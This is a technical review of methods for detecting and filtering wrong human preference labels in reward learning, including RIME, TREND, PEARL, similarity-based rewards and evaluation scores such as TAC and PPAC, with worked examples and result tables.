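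In practice the second opinion wouldn't be independent. The ten starting labels in this check contained no deliberate errors. If a careless person had supplied them, each wrong label would have counted in the wrong direction for every new pair. In a test on the four Meta-World tasks, policies did almost as well with labels from four non-roboticists as with scripted labels, including 70% against 71% on the drawer task. That suggests people make few errors on so small a set, or that those errors have little effect on the policies.

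Policy success may depend little on the quality of the reward. On the drawer task, adding pseudo-labels to ten labels raised success from 36% to 71%, but a policy trained with every reward set to zero succeeded 61% of the time. On sweep-into, pseudo-labels that were wrong a third of the time gave 58% success, compared with 59% for labels from the true reward on the same pairs. A physical robot arm opened a drawer in seven of ten trials with pseudo-labels and five of ten without, but that is too few trials to show much.

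### Carrying labels from one task to another

The earlier *PEARL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) reused labels from a different task, transferring comparisons of a robot arm pressing a button to tasks such as opening a drawer. An ordinary distance between segments from these two tasks means little, because the same number may describe a button in one and a handle in the other. *PEARL* therefore used the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which here compares distances within one task with distances within the other.

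Let d_s be the distance between two segments of the source task and d_t the distance between two segments of the target task. The calculation looks for a transport plan T that minimises

sum over all i, i′, j, j′ of |d_s(x_i, x_i′) − d_t(y_j, y_j′)|² × T_ij × T_i′j′

The sum is small when segments that are far apart in one task are matched with segments that are far apart in the other. Suppose the source task has three segments at 0, 1 and 3 on a scale, and people judged 3 the best and 0 the worst. The target task has segments at 20, 21 and 23. Matching 0 with 20, 1 with 21 and 3 with 23 preserves every distance, so the sum is zero. The labels then transfer through these matches, making 23 the best and 20 the worst.

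However, the pattern of distances doesn't show which end is good. If the target segments are at 20, 22 and 23, the only perfect match reverses the order, pairing 0 with 23, 1 with 22 and 3 with 20. If 23 is still the best, every transferred label is wrong. An exact reversal is less likely with real trajectories because they have many more dimensions, but the method has no labels from the target task to detect one.

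To label a new pair, PEARL averages the source labels, giving more weight to pairs that match the new one well. It then rounds every result to a definite preference, even for near-ties and poor matches, whereas VOTP drops weak cases. The transferred labels agreed with the true reward 75% of the time on average, ranging from 63% to 87%. Labels for opening a drawer were 77% correct whether they were transferred from pressing a button or from closing a tap.

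Even so, policies trained on the transferred labels opened the drawer in about 80% of trials, compared with 97% for labels from the true reward. Transferring labels by plain similarity between segments gave 18% from the button task and 56% from the tap task. Liu and colleagues then replaced the usual reward model with one that predicts both a reward and an uncertainty for each step, which raised success on the drawer to 84% and 91%. In separate tests with 10%, 20% and 30% of labels flipped, the new reward model held up better than the original at the higher rates.

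A method that gets a quarter of its labels wrong is a poor replacement for careful human labels, but it could still help check noisy ones. If the method is 77% accurate, people err on 30% of pairs, and the errors are independent, a filter that keeps only the human labels the method agrees with would keep 61% of them, and 89% of those would be correct.

### Similarity to everything people preferred

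VOTP and PEARL both rely on the order within each labelled pair. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) instead puts all the preferred trajectories in one group and all the rejected ones in another, and no longer records which trajectory beat which.

The network encodes each trajectory as a vector. In each training round, it randomly splits the preferred and rejected groups into two halves each and computes a summary vector for each half. Training pulls the two preferred summaries together and pushes them away from the rejected ones. After training, the network computes one fixed summary of the whole preferred group. The reward at any moment is the cosine similarity between that summary and the encoding of the trajectory so far.

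Grouping loses information even if every label is right. A drawer that opens 10 cm beats one that stays shut but loses to one that opens fully, so equally good attempts end up in both groups. If people compare random pairs without errors, a trajectory that is better than a share q of the others lands in the preferred group with probability q. If a share e of the labels are flipped at random, the probability becomes

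e + (1 − 2e) × q

When 20% of the labels are flipped, the best trajectories end up in the preferred group 80% of the time, and the worst trajectories end up there 20% of the time. When 40% are flipped, these rates become 60% and 40%. The preferred group is still better on average, but by a much smaller margin.

The noise tests follow this pattern. Rajaram and colleagues took six datasets of human labels, two for each of two locomotion robots and two for a simulated kitchen, and flipped some of the labels, adding to any errors already there. The table gives the average score over the six datasets.

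| Labels flipped | Similarity to preferred group | Preference Transformer | Preference Transformer, dropping high-loss labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78 | 77 | 75 |
| 10% | 78 | 77 | 74 |
| 20% | 78 | 67 | 71 |
| 40% | 71 | 61 | 64 |

Agents trained on the true reward averaged 76, so these scores can't show which learned reward is closer to what people wanted. Rajaram and colleagues therefore also measured the correlation between each learned reward and the true one. On one dataset of a two-legged walker, the correlation for similarity to the preferred group was 0.73 with no labels flipped, 0.56 with 20% flipped and 0.32 with 40% flipped. The correlation for Preference Transformer fell from 0.34 to 0.04. But on one of the kitchen datasets, similarity to the preferred group was almost unrelated to the true reward at every noise level, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.06.

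The grouping itself seems to matter. Comparing individual trajectories instead of groups and then fitting a Bradley-Terry model lowered the score for a one-legged hopper with 20% flips from 83 to 64. On datasets with many expert trajectories, the two versions did about equally well.

One t-SNE plot, which maps the hopper trajectories by their learned features, comes close to showing how a distance filter would work. Several trajectories that people labelled as preferred, despite low true rewards, lie far from the summary of the preferred group. A filter could flag such labels as suspicious without any demonstrations. The evidence is thin, though, because it covers one dataset and t-SNE distorts long distances. A low true reward also doesn't prove that the label was a mistake, since trajectories chosen out of an unusual but sincere preference would also lie far from the majority's favourites.

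### Dropping pairs that contradict a score

In Crowley and colleagues' capture-the-flag system, *SPLASH!*, the share of random choices serves as the distance from the demonstrations. The system removes pairs whose ordering contradicts the final result, but keeps ties. The paper doesn't report the proportion of pairs removed, which would have directly estimated how often the trajectory closer to the demonstrator was not the better one.

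The system also shows why comparing short segments can go wrong. Its predecessor, D-REX, trained on pairs of segments in which the one from the better trajectory always started at the same time as the other or later. Without this rule, an early segment of a good trajectory could outrank a late segment of a bad one, even if the late segment showed more progress. But the rule also teaches the reward model to favor later segments, which is wrong in a game where a team can lose its lead.

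Crowley and colleagues instead compare whole games, sampling only some time steps to save computation. They add a second training objective that requires the end of a won game to earn more than the start of either game in the pair, and the end of a lost game to earn less. A filter for drawer segments has the same difficulty with timing. If one clip shows the approach and the other shows the pull, their distances to the demonstrations partly reflect which stage each clip covers.

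### Which results test whether closer means better?

Tian and Goel assume that scenes closer to the recording are better, since their realism score uses the same features as their distance. Search-based weighting doesn't need this assumption, but its comparison with SEABO tests it. In that comparison, the nearest-step distance mostly failed as a reward. Luu and colleagues provide the most favourable test, in which labels usually matched the true reward when the difference in progress was large. But that result is for ordered progress, and temporal transport produced much worse policies in the same experiments.

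VOTP, PEARL and the work by Rajaram and colleagues test a different idea, that behaviour is good if it resembles what people preferred. Their results are often encouraging, but they can't show how well a few demonstrations would work as the reference. Because its ranking can be wrong, *SPLASH!* corrects it with a score that most robot tasks lack.

All of these checks use a programmed reward or score as the standard. None of them measures how often the order by demonstration distance agrees with careful human judgements of the same pairs, which is the figure needed to assess a filter. Tian and Goel's 500 ranked pairs could provide a first estimate for traffic, because each pair has a human ranking and recorded driving to measure against.

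## How do filters that use no distance find bad labels?

Most published filters for noisy preference labels need no demonstrations. They usually look for errors by comparing each label with the predictions of a reward model that is still training on all the labels.

### The small-loss principle

The *small-loss principle* treats labels with a low loss as probably correct and labels with a high loss as probably wrong. For example, after a few hundred comparisons of the drawer arm, a reward model may have learned roughly that an open drawer is better than a shut one. In a pair where A opens the drawer and B doesn't, the model might give A a total reward 2 points higher, which means it predicts that a person will pick A 88% of the time. The loss is then 0.13 if the label is "A" and 2.13 if it is "B".

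In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) justify this with earlier findings that neural networks learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions. Correct labels on similar pairs all push the model the same way, while scattered flipped labels push it in different directions and partly cancel out, so the model fits them later, one at a time. A filter has to act after the model has learned the general pattern but before it memorises the flipped labels, because their loss is then as low as that of correct ones.

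The loss also can't separate good labels from bad ones when the model predicts 50%, because either answer then has a loss of 0.69. Such predictions are common for new labels, because many systems collect labels for the pairs on which several reward models disagree most. The filter can only check these labels after the model has learned more from other pairs.

A worse problem is that a small-loss filter can reinforce the model's mistakes. If the early comparisons mostly show the arm approaching the handle, the model may learn that only being near the handle matters. A person then compares an arm that has opened the drawer and let go with an arm that hovers at the handle, and correctly picks the first. This label has a high loss, so the filter drops it. The model keeps favouring the hovering arm, and the next correct label of this kind has a high loss too. In ordinary training these labels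 would change the model most, but the filter can't tell a correct label with a high loss from a wrong one.

### RIME: one threshold for keeping labels, another for flipping them

RIME was an early filter of this kind for robot tasks, and later methods often use it as a baseline. It builds on PEBBLE, a widely used preference-based method with no protection against wrong labels. Each time the reward model trains, RIME computes the loss of every label and applies two thresholds:

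```
keep the label if       loss < -ln(ρ) + ρ/2 + β × s
flip the label if       loss > 3 × ln(10), about 6.9
otherwise leave it out of this update
```

The first two terms of the lower threshold come from a lower bound on the loss of a wrong label. If the loss on a correct label is at most ρ, the model gives the correct answer a probability of at least exp(−ρ). The wrong answer then has a probability of at most 1 − exp(−ρ), so its loss is at least −ln(1 − exp(−ρ)), which is about −ln(ρ) + ρ/2 when ρ is small. In practice, RIME sets ρ to the largest loss among the labels it kept in the previous update.

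The last term adds some tolerance, because the agent keeps producing kinds of behaviour that the reward model hasn't seen. Here s is the standard deviation of the losses, and β falls from 3 to 1 during training. With ρ = 0.1 and s = 0.5, the threshold starts at 3.85 and ends at 2.85. At first, RIME would drop a label only if the model gave the person's answer a probability below about 2%. By the end of training, it would drop a label if that probability was below about 6%. It flips a label when the probability is below 0.1%.

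The calculation assumes that the model already orders the mislabelled pairs correctly, which is doubtful early in training. It also fits near-ties poorly, because an accurate model predicts about 50% for them. Even a correct label then has a loss of about 0.69, so ρ can't be small.

Cheng and colleagues try to reduce early mistakes with a *warm start*. In PEBBLE, the agent first explores without any human labels and earns a reward for reaching states unlike those it has visited. RIME trains the reward model to predict this exploration reward, so that it doesn't begin with random predictions. The agent can then also keep the value estimates it learned while exploring, whereas PEBBLE discards them. But novelty is a weak measure of progress on the task, since an arm waving in an empty corner can be as novel as one opening a drawer.

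The main tests used a scripted teacher that randomly flipped labels at five error rates, up to 30%. The table shows results averaged over all five rates, with success rates for the first three tasks and true rewards for the others.

| Task | PEBBLE | RIME |
|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 50% | 86% |
| Sweep a puck into a hole | 19% | 52% |
| Hammer a nail | 26% | 42% |
| Two-legged walking | 692 | 838 |
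| Cheetah running | 605 | 602 |
| Four-legged walking | 209 | 416 |

RIME helped on every task except cheetah running. On the button task with 30% of labels flipped, removing parts of the method gave the following success rates.

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 22% |
| Warm start only | 26% |
| Warm start and flipping | 35% |
| Warm start and dropping | 51% |
| Dropping and flipping, no warm start | 65% |
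| Full RIME | 80% |

The warm start did little alone but added 15 points when combined with the two thresholds, which fits the idea that a small-loss filter depends on its starting point. Flipping a correct label does more damage than discarding it, but flipping still helped, probably because the threshold for it is so strict.

A simpler filter did nearly as well as RIME on some tasks. It dropped the labels with the highest losses, up to 30% of all labels, which happened to match the true error rate. It reached 74% on the button task, against RIME's 80%, but only 38% on the hammer task, against 59%. Much of RIME's benefit may therefore come from the small-loss principle, which is to trust labels with low loss, and less from its thresholds.

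RIME also needs many labels. On the button task with 10,000 labels, its success rate was almost 100% with 10% of the labels flipped, 92% with 20% flipped, and 39% with 30% flipped. Doubling the number of labels raised the success rate with 30% flipped to 80%. On the hammer task, the success rate was only 2% with 20,000 labels and 30% flipped.

Cheng and colleagues also asked five students with no robotics training to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their answers contradicted a reward experts had written for the task. With 100 labels, RIME still trained the robot to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. That is surprisingly few labels for so much noise, so perhaps many of the contradictions were near-ties, or the students were judging something the written reward left out. The scripted tests, by contrast, mostly flipped labels independently,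 and RIME performs less well when errors follow a pattern.

### TREND: three models that choose labels for one another

If a reward model selects its own training labels, its mistakes affect which labels it picks, and training on those labels reinforces the mistakes. TREND tries to prevent this by using three reward models. The first picks the 60% of labels in each batch with the lowest losses, and the second trains on them. The second picks labels for the third, and the third for the first. The models start with different random weights and see the labels in different orders, so some of their mistakes should differ.

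Huang and colleagues tested this exchange on the hammer task with 40% of labels flipped. Exchanging labels gave a higher success rate than letting each model choose its own, and both did better than PEBBLE. But all three models learn from the same labels, so an exchange can't remove a mistake that most of the labels share.

In the same task, about 80% of the labels that the models trained on were correct, up from 60%. Out of every 100 labels, TREND therefore kept about 48 correct and 12 wrong, removing 28 of the 40 wrong labels and 12 of the 60 correct ones. An agreement filter would reach the same accuracy if its distance ordered 73% of pairs correctly and its errors were independent of the teacher's, but it would keep 55% of the labels instead of 60%. The labels that Liu and colleagues transferred between robot tasks were about that accurate.

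Keeping a fixed share of labels wastes correct ones when there is less noise. With 20% of labels flipped, even a perfect filter that keeps only 60% discards a quarter of the correct labels. Huang and colleagues tried shares from 50% to 65% with 40% of labels flipped and found that most worked well, though performance could fall at either end of that range. They suggest matching the share to the estimated proportion of correct labels, much as Pan and colleagues do for chatbots.

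TREND uses demonstrations to train the agent, not to choose labels. The agent first learns to copy the demonstrator's actions, which replaces PEBBLE's period of free exploration. Later, demonstrations make up half of each batch that trains the agent, falling to a quarter over the first 50,000 steps, and a penalty discourages actions that differ from the demonstrator's. The reward models don't compare anything with the demonstrations. The demonstrations still affect the labels indirectly, because the teacher gets more useful clips to compare when the arm starts out reaching for the handle.

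The main experiments covered button pressing with one demonstration, drawer opening with two, and hammering with three. A scripted teacher flipped 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels. TREND had the highest success rate on every task at every noise level, and it exceeded 80% on all three tasks even with 40% of labels flipped. PEBBLE and RIME received the same demonstrations in the same way. With 40% of labels flipped, TREND outperformed methods given the same demonstrations by nearly 40 percentage points on the button task, 60 on the drawer and 70 on the hammer.

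A separate test on the button task, again with 40% of labels flipped, shows how much each part contributed. PEBBLE failed completely. The three-model selection raised success to about 40% without any demonstration, and adding one demonstration raised it to about 90%. A demonstration without the selection prevented total failure but left performance far from good. The 90% therefore doesn't measure the filter alone, since more than half of it appeared only when the agent could also copy a correct attempt.

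### A vision-language model as the labeller

Huang and colleagues also replaced the scripted teacher with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024 that is much weaker than current ones. The system showed the model images of two segments with a description of the task, and skipped the pair if the model gave no preference. On the drawer task, 36.4% of the model's labels were wrong. An agent trained on all the labels succeeded about 20% of the time, or about 40% with one demonstration, while TREND reached about 90%.

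This is a more realistic test than random flips, because a model's errors probably depend on what the images show. On this task, the errors were evidently scattered enough for the reward models to learn the right pattern from the correct labels. But on the button and hammer tasks, up to half of the labels were wrong, and TREND performed as poorly as the method without a filter.

No small-loss filter can be expected to work when 50% of the labels are wrong. If the errors are random, the labels contain no pattern to learn, and a pair has a low loss only by chance. A demonstration distance could still rank the pairs, but combining it with these labels would be no more accurate than using the distance alone.

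### Trust in each labeller

When the dataset records who gave each label, a method can judge people instead of single answers. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* adds a trust value α to the Bradley-Terry formula for each labeller:

P(labeller prefers A to B) = σ(α × (R(A) − R(B)))

If A's reward is 2 higher than B's, a labeller with trust value α = 1 is predicted to pick A 88% of the time. With α = 0, the prediction is always 50%, so the labeller's answers have no effect on the reward model. With α = −1, the prediction is 12%, and each time this labeller picks B, training raises the reward of A. The trust values and the reward model are trained together, so a labeller's trust value rises when their answers match the reward model's current ranking and falls when they contradict it.

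As with weights on single comparisons, it is impossible to tell from the labels alone whether the whole ranking is reversed. The method therefore starts with a reward of zero for everything and equal trust in every labeller, so the first update is roughly a majority vote. In simulations with ten labellers, it ranked in the right direction about 99% of the time when reliable labellers outnumbered reversed ones. When it started with large random rewards instead, that fell to about 57%.

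The method did well when the errors came from one labeller. On the sweeping task, where one of four simulated labellers always gave reversed labels, agents succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with roughly half that for RIME and near zero for PEBBLE. A labeller who is always wrong can be more useful than one who answers at random. With 500 comparisons on a walking task, the agent earned a reward of 533 when two labellers were reliable, two were random and one was reversed, but only 263 when a third random labeller replaced the reversed one. With 3,000 comparisons, the difference disappeared.

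A single trust value per labeller can't identify an occasional mistake by someone who is usually careful. It also recovers little from a labeller who reverses only some of their answers, because their trust settles near zero. The paper also warns that a labeller with a legitimate minority view could get negative trust. The system would then train on the opposite of what that person wants, which is worse than ignoring them.

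### Reward models that satisfy most of the labels

In *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoid deciding which labels are wrong. They begin with all the reward functions that a network could represent, and each label rules out the functions that rank its pair the other way. If every label is correct, the remaining functions must include the person's real reward, but a single wrong label rules it out permanently.

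One remedy is to process labels in batches, usually of ten, and count each label as a vote for every reward function that agrees with it. If the user assumes that at most 20% of labels are wrong, a function is kept if it gets at least eight of the ten votes. The real reward gets at least eight if no more than two labels are wrong, whichever they are. In practice, the method can't list every function, so it trains 16 networks to get enough votes and averages their rewards.

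The guarantee has to hold in every batch. A person who errs independently on 20% of pairs would make more than two mistakes in about a third of batches of ten, so a safe limit has to be well above the average of two. But a higher limit removes fewer reward functions per batch and probably requires more labels.

In simulations, the method lost much less reward than a method based on PEBBLE as more labels were flipped. On a task where a cart swings up a pole, its reward fell from 138 with no flipped labels to 111 with 30% flipped, while the PEBBLE-based method's fell from 143 to 43. On two-legged walking, its reward fell from 459 to 417, and the PEBBLE-based method's fell from 444 to 277. The researchers set the assumed error rate to the true one in these tests, which a user couldn't do. They also tried other assumed rates on the walking task with 20% of labels flipped. An assumed rate of zero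 hurt performance badly, but a rate of 30% made little difference.

Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026), in *RoDiF*, apply the same idea directly to a robot's policy, without a reward model. They started with policies that could do a task in several ways and used comparisons to favour one way. In one task, an arm passed obstacles on the preferred left side 20% of the time before training, 88% after training on correct labels, and 84% after training with 30% of the labels flipped. On a harder block-stacking task, the robot used the preferred order 26%, 52% and 41% of the time under the same three conditions. Vatsa and colleagues found that the assumed error rate should match or slightly exceed the true one. When it was set to 80%, the method ignored too many valid comparisons.

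### Two signals from chatbot training

Two filters for labels on chatbot answers resemble parts of a demonstration filter. One is SelectiveRM, the partial-transport method by Pan and colleagues, which treats a label as suspicious if it disagrees with the reward model's predictions for similar answers. This is close to the small-loss principle, except that a label can also match the prediction for a neighbouring answer. SelectiveRM uses no demonstrations, so it has no outside standard of a good answer.

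Using text similarity helped less than allowing the method to leave some labels unmatched. On the safety data, the mean squared error was 0.062 when the method could discard labels but ignored the text, and 0.057 when it did both. The same experiments tested Co-Teaching, an earlier method in which two networks choose low-loss examples for each other, much as TREND's three do. On the helpfulness data, Co-Teaching lowered the error only from 0.083 to 0.080, while SelectiveRM reached 0.063. Which labels were wrong in these tests depended on the content of the answers, which may explain why Co-Teaching helped so little. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method could also fail if wrong labels form a consistent pattern.

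The other signal is the size of the reward gap, which gives a margin filter based on a reward model instead of distance. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, train a first reward model on all the labels and use it to score both answers in each pair. They keep the pairs whose scores differ most, whichever answer the person preferred, and train a new reward model on those pairs.

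They argue that a single label represents a close pair poorly. The label treats people's preference for an answer as certain, which is nearly right if they would prefer it 95% of the time but not if they would prefer it 55% of the time. To check this, they had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs twelve times each. In the fifth of pairs with the largest reward gaps, GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 83%, but in the fifth with the smallest gaps, it agreed on less than half. This supports the idea that labels on close pairs are less reliable, but the evidence is partly circular because the reward model learned from the same labels, and conflicting labels on similar answers would themselves produce a small gap.

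The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained chatbot's answer to the answer people had preferred in the dataset. For the filtered data, it gives the best result among the shares the researchers tried.

| Chatbot | All pairs | Largest gaps | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 65% | 70% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80% | 90% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64% | 75% | 50% |

Keeping fewer than half of the pairs generally made the results worse, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the remaining preferences being too simple. Reward models trained on filtered pairs predicted held-out human choices no better than those trained on random subsets. The gain from filtering must have come from something other than better prediction, perhaps the size of the reward differences, so it isn't evidence that the filter removed many wrong labels.

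### What a demonstration distance can detect

All of these signals except the labeller's identity come from the pattern of the labels and the behaviour (or text) they describe. A demonstration distance ranks each pair without using any labels, so its ranking can contradict the majority.

A small-loss filter can remove correct labels when labellers repeatedly make the same mistake. Suppose they compare an arm that moves busily around a drawer handle with one that slowly pulls the drawer open, and 70% of the labels favour the busy arm only because it looks more competent. The reward model will learn to give that answer a probability of 70%, so those labels have a loss of 0.36, and the 30% that favour the slow pull have a loss of 1.20. The filter removes the labels with the highest loss first, and here those are the correct ones. A distance that follows progress through a demonstration would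 probably keep them.

Suppose instead that the two arms are a slow pull and a quick yank, and that 70% of the labels favour the slow pull because there are glasses in the drawer. The losses are the same as before, but the small-loss filter now keeps the labels that reflect what people want. An agreement filter is likely to discard those labels if the demonstrator yanked the drawer open. Neither the losses nor the distances show which of the two situations applies.

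| Type of label | Small loss | Trust per labeller | Demonstration distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional slip on an easy pair | Can detect it once the model has learned the pattern | Can't detect it | Can detect it if the features show the difference |
| Answers from someone who always reverses | Detects some of them | Can correct them if reliable labellers are more numerous | Can detect them |
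| Mistake that most labellers share | Tends to keep it | Tends to keep it | Can detect it if the distance doesn't share it |
| Real preference that most labellers share but the demonstrator ignored | Tends to keep it | Tends to keep it | Tends to discard it |

A distance is also available before anyone has labelled a pair, when a small-loss filter is least reliable. One could therefore apply an agreement filter to the first few hundred labels, train a reward model on the labels it keeps, and then switch to small-loss selection. Nobody seems to have tried this. The closest result is discouraging, since training reward models on SEABO's nearest-step rewards before the labels usually gave worse results than training on the labels alone. But those models learned the distance's rewards directly, while a model trained on filtered labels would learn only from human answers. An ordered distance might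 also work better than the nearest-step one.

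## How can one tell whether a filter works?

Researchers can test a filter by checking the labels it keeps, the reward model trained on those labels, and the agent trained with that reward model. The agent's behaviour matters most, but it depends on many things besides the filter.

### Counting right and wrong labels

With a scripted teacher, the correct label for every pair is known, so retained accuracy and retention rate can be computed by counting. The share of wrong labels the filter removes and the share of correct labels it loses are also worth reporting.

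These counts weight all correct labels equally, though some are more useful than others. Suppose a filter keeps 600 labels, all correct, but every one compares an open drawer with a shut one. The reward model then learns nothing about how to approach the handle. Luu and colleagues' strictest threshold had a similar effect. Counting labels separately for each stage of the task would reveal the problem.

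### Ranking trajectories the reward model hasn't seen

The next test is whether the reward model puts new trajectories in the order a person would. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced a score for this, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* (TAC):

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that have the same order in the person's judgment and under the reward, and Q is the number that have opposite orders. X is the number tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's judgment. The score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

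Suppose a person compares ten new pairs of drawer attempts, picks a winner in nine and calls one a tie. The reward model ranks seven of the nine the same way as the person and two the opposite way, and gives slightly different totals to the tied pair. TAC is then (7 − 2)/√(9 × 10), or 0.53. If the model had ranked all nine the same way as the person, TAC would have been only 0.95, because a neural network almost never gives two trajectories exactly equal totals. Without ties, TAC is twice the share of pairs in the right order, minus 1, so a score of 0.6 means 80% of pairs are in the right order.

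TAC requires human comparisons but not the true reward, and multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change it. Muslimani and colleagues also prove that it is unaffected by *potential-based shaping*, a standard way to add hints about progress without changing which policy is best. The shaping result holds only if the trajectories being compared start from the same distribution of states. Segments cut from different stages of a task start from different distributions, so whole attempts make better test pairs.

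There is some evidence that rewards with a higher TAC produce better agents. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained on the final rewards hit the landing pad 63% of the time if the practitioner had seen the TAC after each change, and 20% if not. But the two groups had only six and five people.

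The two measures can also disagree. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, compared PEBBLE with R4, their method for learning from ratings such as "bad" or "good". On a cheetah-running task, PEBBLE's reward had a TAC of 0.88 and R4's had 0.60, yet R4's agent earned 748 and PEBBLE's 464. On two other tasks, R4 was ahead on both measures. They calculated TAC on the trajectories met during training, which may explain the cheetah result. If each method's TAC came from its own agent's trajectories, the two rewards were tested on different data. A comparison of filters should use the same held-out pairs for all of them.

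Easy test pairs can also hide flaws in a reward. *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, by Wang, Ou and colleagues, used pairs with one trajectory from an expert agent and one from a half-trained agent. It compared the true reward with versions that added a bonus for an unrelated second goal. TAC was 1.0 for all of them, even with a large bonus, because every version still gave the expert's trajectory a higher score.

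Their alternative is the *Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient* (PPAC), which replaces the pairs with a ladder of policies:

1. Train a starting policy to copy the rejected trajectories.
2. Estimate from the preferred trajectories how valuable each action is to an expert.
3. Improve the starting policy in small steps towards the expert, and save several policies along the way.
4. Let each saved policy act, and rank the policies by the reward they collect from the reward model under test.
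5. Calculate the Spearman correlation between this ranking and the order in which the policies were saved, and average it over the starting states.

If the reward model swaps the top two of five policies, the rank correlation is 0.9. On a simulated cheetah, PPAC gave 0.99 to the true reward, 0.75 to the one with a small bonus and 0.52 to the one with a large bonus.

PPAC is a poor way to evaluate a demonstration filter because it assumes that every preferred trajectory comes from an expert who is optimal under the true reward. It therefore measures progress towards expert behaviour. If people sincerely prefer something the demonstrator never did, a filter could score well by discarding their labels. TAC on difficult, unfiltered pairs avoids this assumption.

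### Training an agent

Most published studies report only the success rate or true reward of a trained agent. But a good reward model can produce a bad agent through unlucky training or poor settings, and the reverse also happens, especially in offline learning. Judging a filter by agent results therefore requires many runs, and it reveals little about why the filter helped or failed.

The largest test of noise filters so far is *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (January 2026), in which Li, Kethireddy and Das asked whether RIME, which drops or flips labels with a high loss, still works when errors follow a pattern. The test is limited because they call one kind of noise harder to detect than another if RIME's agent gets less reward under it, without counting how many wrong labels RIME removed.

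### Errors that follow a pattern

Li, Kethireddy and Das used a scripted teacher and made 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of its labels wrong. They compared random flips with several kinds of structured noise.

| Noise | Labels most likely to be wrong |
|---|---|
| Similarity | Pairs whose trajectories are close together, measured directly or between learned embeddings |
| Magnitude | Pairs in which one trajectory has much larger joint torques (or, in Meta-World, larger gripper movements) |
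| Margin | Pairs to which the current reward model gives the closest totals |
| Hybrid | Pairs with a high weighted sum of the margin score and a similarity or magnitude score |
| Adversarial | Pairs on which the current reward model finds the wrong answer most believable |

One version of similarity noise flips a label with probability 1/D², capped at 1, where D is the distance between the two trajectories. Trajectories 4 apart have a 6% chance of a wrong label, trajectories 2 apart have a 25% chance, and any pair closer than 1 always gets a wrong label.

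The tasks were two-legged walking, cheetah running, four-legged walking, pressing a button, sweeping a puck into a hole and hammering a nail. Each setting had five runs. The table shows the average final return in two settings where the type of noise made a large difference. PEBBLE has no protection against wrong labels.

| Noise | Hammer, 20% wrong: RIME | Hammer, 20% wrong: PEBBLE | Cheetah, 40% wrong: RIME | Cheetah, 40% wrong: PEBBLE |
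|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 2,616 | 1,608 | 309 | 234 |
| Magnitude | 2,798 | 1,610 | 114 | 135 |
| Similarity (direct) | 1,066 | 2,023 | 270 | 231 |
| Margin | 1,212 | 1,811 | 2 | 188 |
| Similarity and margin | 954 | 2,129 | 0.04 | 280 |

With random flips, RIME outperformed PEBBLE on both tasks. On the hammer task, similarity and margin noise cut RIME's return by more than half, while PEBBLE's return went up. These errors were therefore not inherently more harmful than random flips. PEBBLE also trains on every wrong label, so missing some of them can't alone explain why RIME fell behind. RIME probably dropped or flipped correct labels, though other differences between the methods, such as RIME's warm start, could have contributed.

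Over all six tasks, RIME earned less reward under structured noise than under the same rate of random flips in 114 of 156 comparisons. But magnitude noise was often easier than random flips. With 40% of labels wrong on the button task, RIME earned 2,907 under magnitude noise and 1,238 under random flips. Li, Kethireddy and Das suggest that such errors are easy to recognise because they share an obvious feature. Even adversarial noise, which they designed to get past RIME, did less harm than random flips at every rate on two-legged walking.

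The paper's abstract overstates how often methods without denoising beat a noise-robust one when it says they can do so "in the majority of settings". In the paper's tables, RIME earned higher returns than PEBBLE in 93 of 132 comparisons under structured noise, although it won only 10 of 28 on the cheetah. The abstract's claim seems to come from comparing RIME with three other methods at once. RIME missed first place in 94% of cases on the cheetah, 63% on two-legged walking and 56% on four-legged walking. Four equally good methods would each miss first place 75% of the time, so only the cheetah figure counts against RIME. Individual results are also uncertain, because returns often varied by a hundred points or more between runs.

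The choice of hybrid noise adds some bias. For the magnitude hybrid on the walking and running tasks, Li, Kethireddy and Das tried several weights and picked one for each task and noise rate. They probably picked the most harmful weight, which would make this type of noise look harder than it would with a fixed weight.

The scripted errors are also harsher than human uncertainty. Margin noise makes the label wrong on every pair it selects, and the similarity rule above does the same to very close pairs. But a person who can't tell two clips apart would guess right half the time.

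A test with vision-language models as labellers was more realistic. The smallest, Qwen 2.5 VL 7B, got 46% of its labels wrong on a task where a cart has to balance a pole. An agent trained on those labels had a return of −201, compared with −2,237 for an agent trained on labels randomly flipped at the same rate (higher is better). Most of the model's mistakes were on nearly identical images, where a wrong label does little harm. No model's labels produced an agent that could do a harder task, in which a robot arm pushes a ball into a goal.

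Results on random flips don't show how a filter handles errors that people or models actually make. This applies to the main results for RIME and to the scripted tests by Huang and colleagues. Li, Kethireddy and Das couldn't test TREND because its code wasn't public. TREND also selects labels by low loss, so it may have the same weakness, though the demonstrations its agent copies could offset some of the damage.

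### Does the result carry over to distance filters?

The study didn't test any filter based on demonstrations. A distance filter wouldn't fail in the same way, because its distances don't depend on the labels, but it has its own difficulty with similar trajectories. If the distance obeys the triangle inequality, similar trajectories are nearly the same distance from the demonstrations, so their order is close to random.

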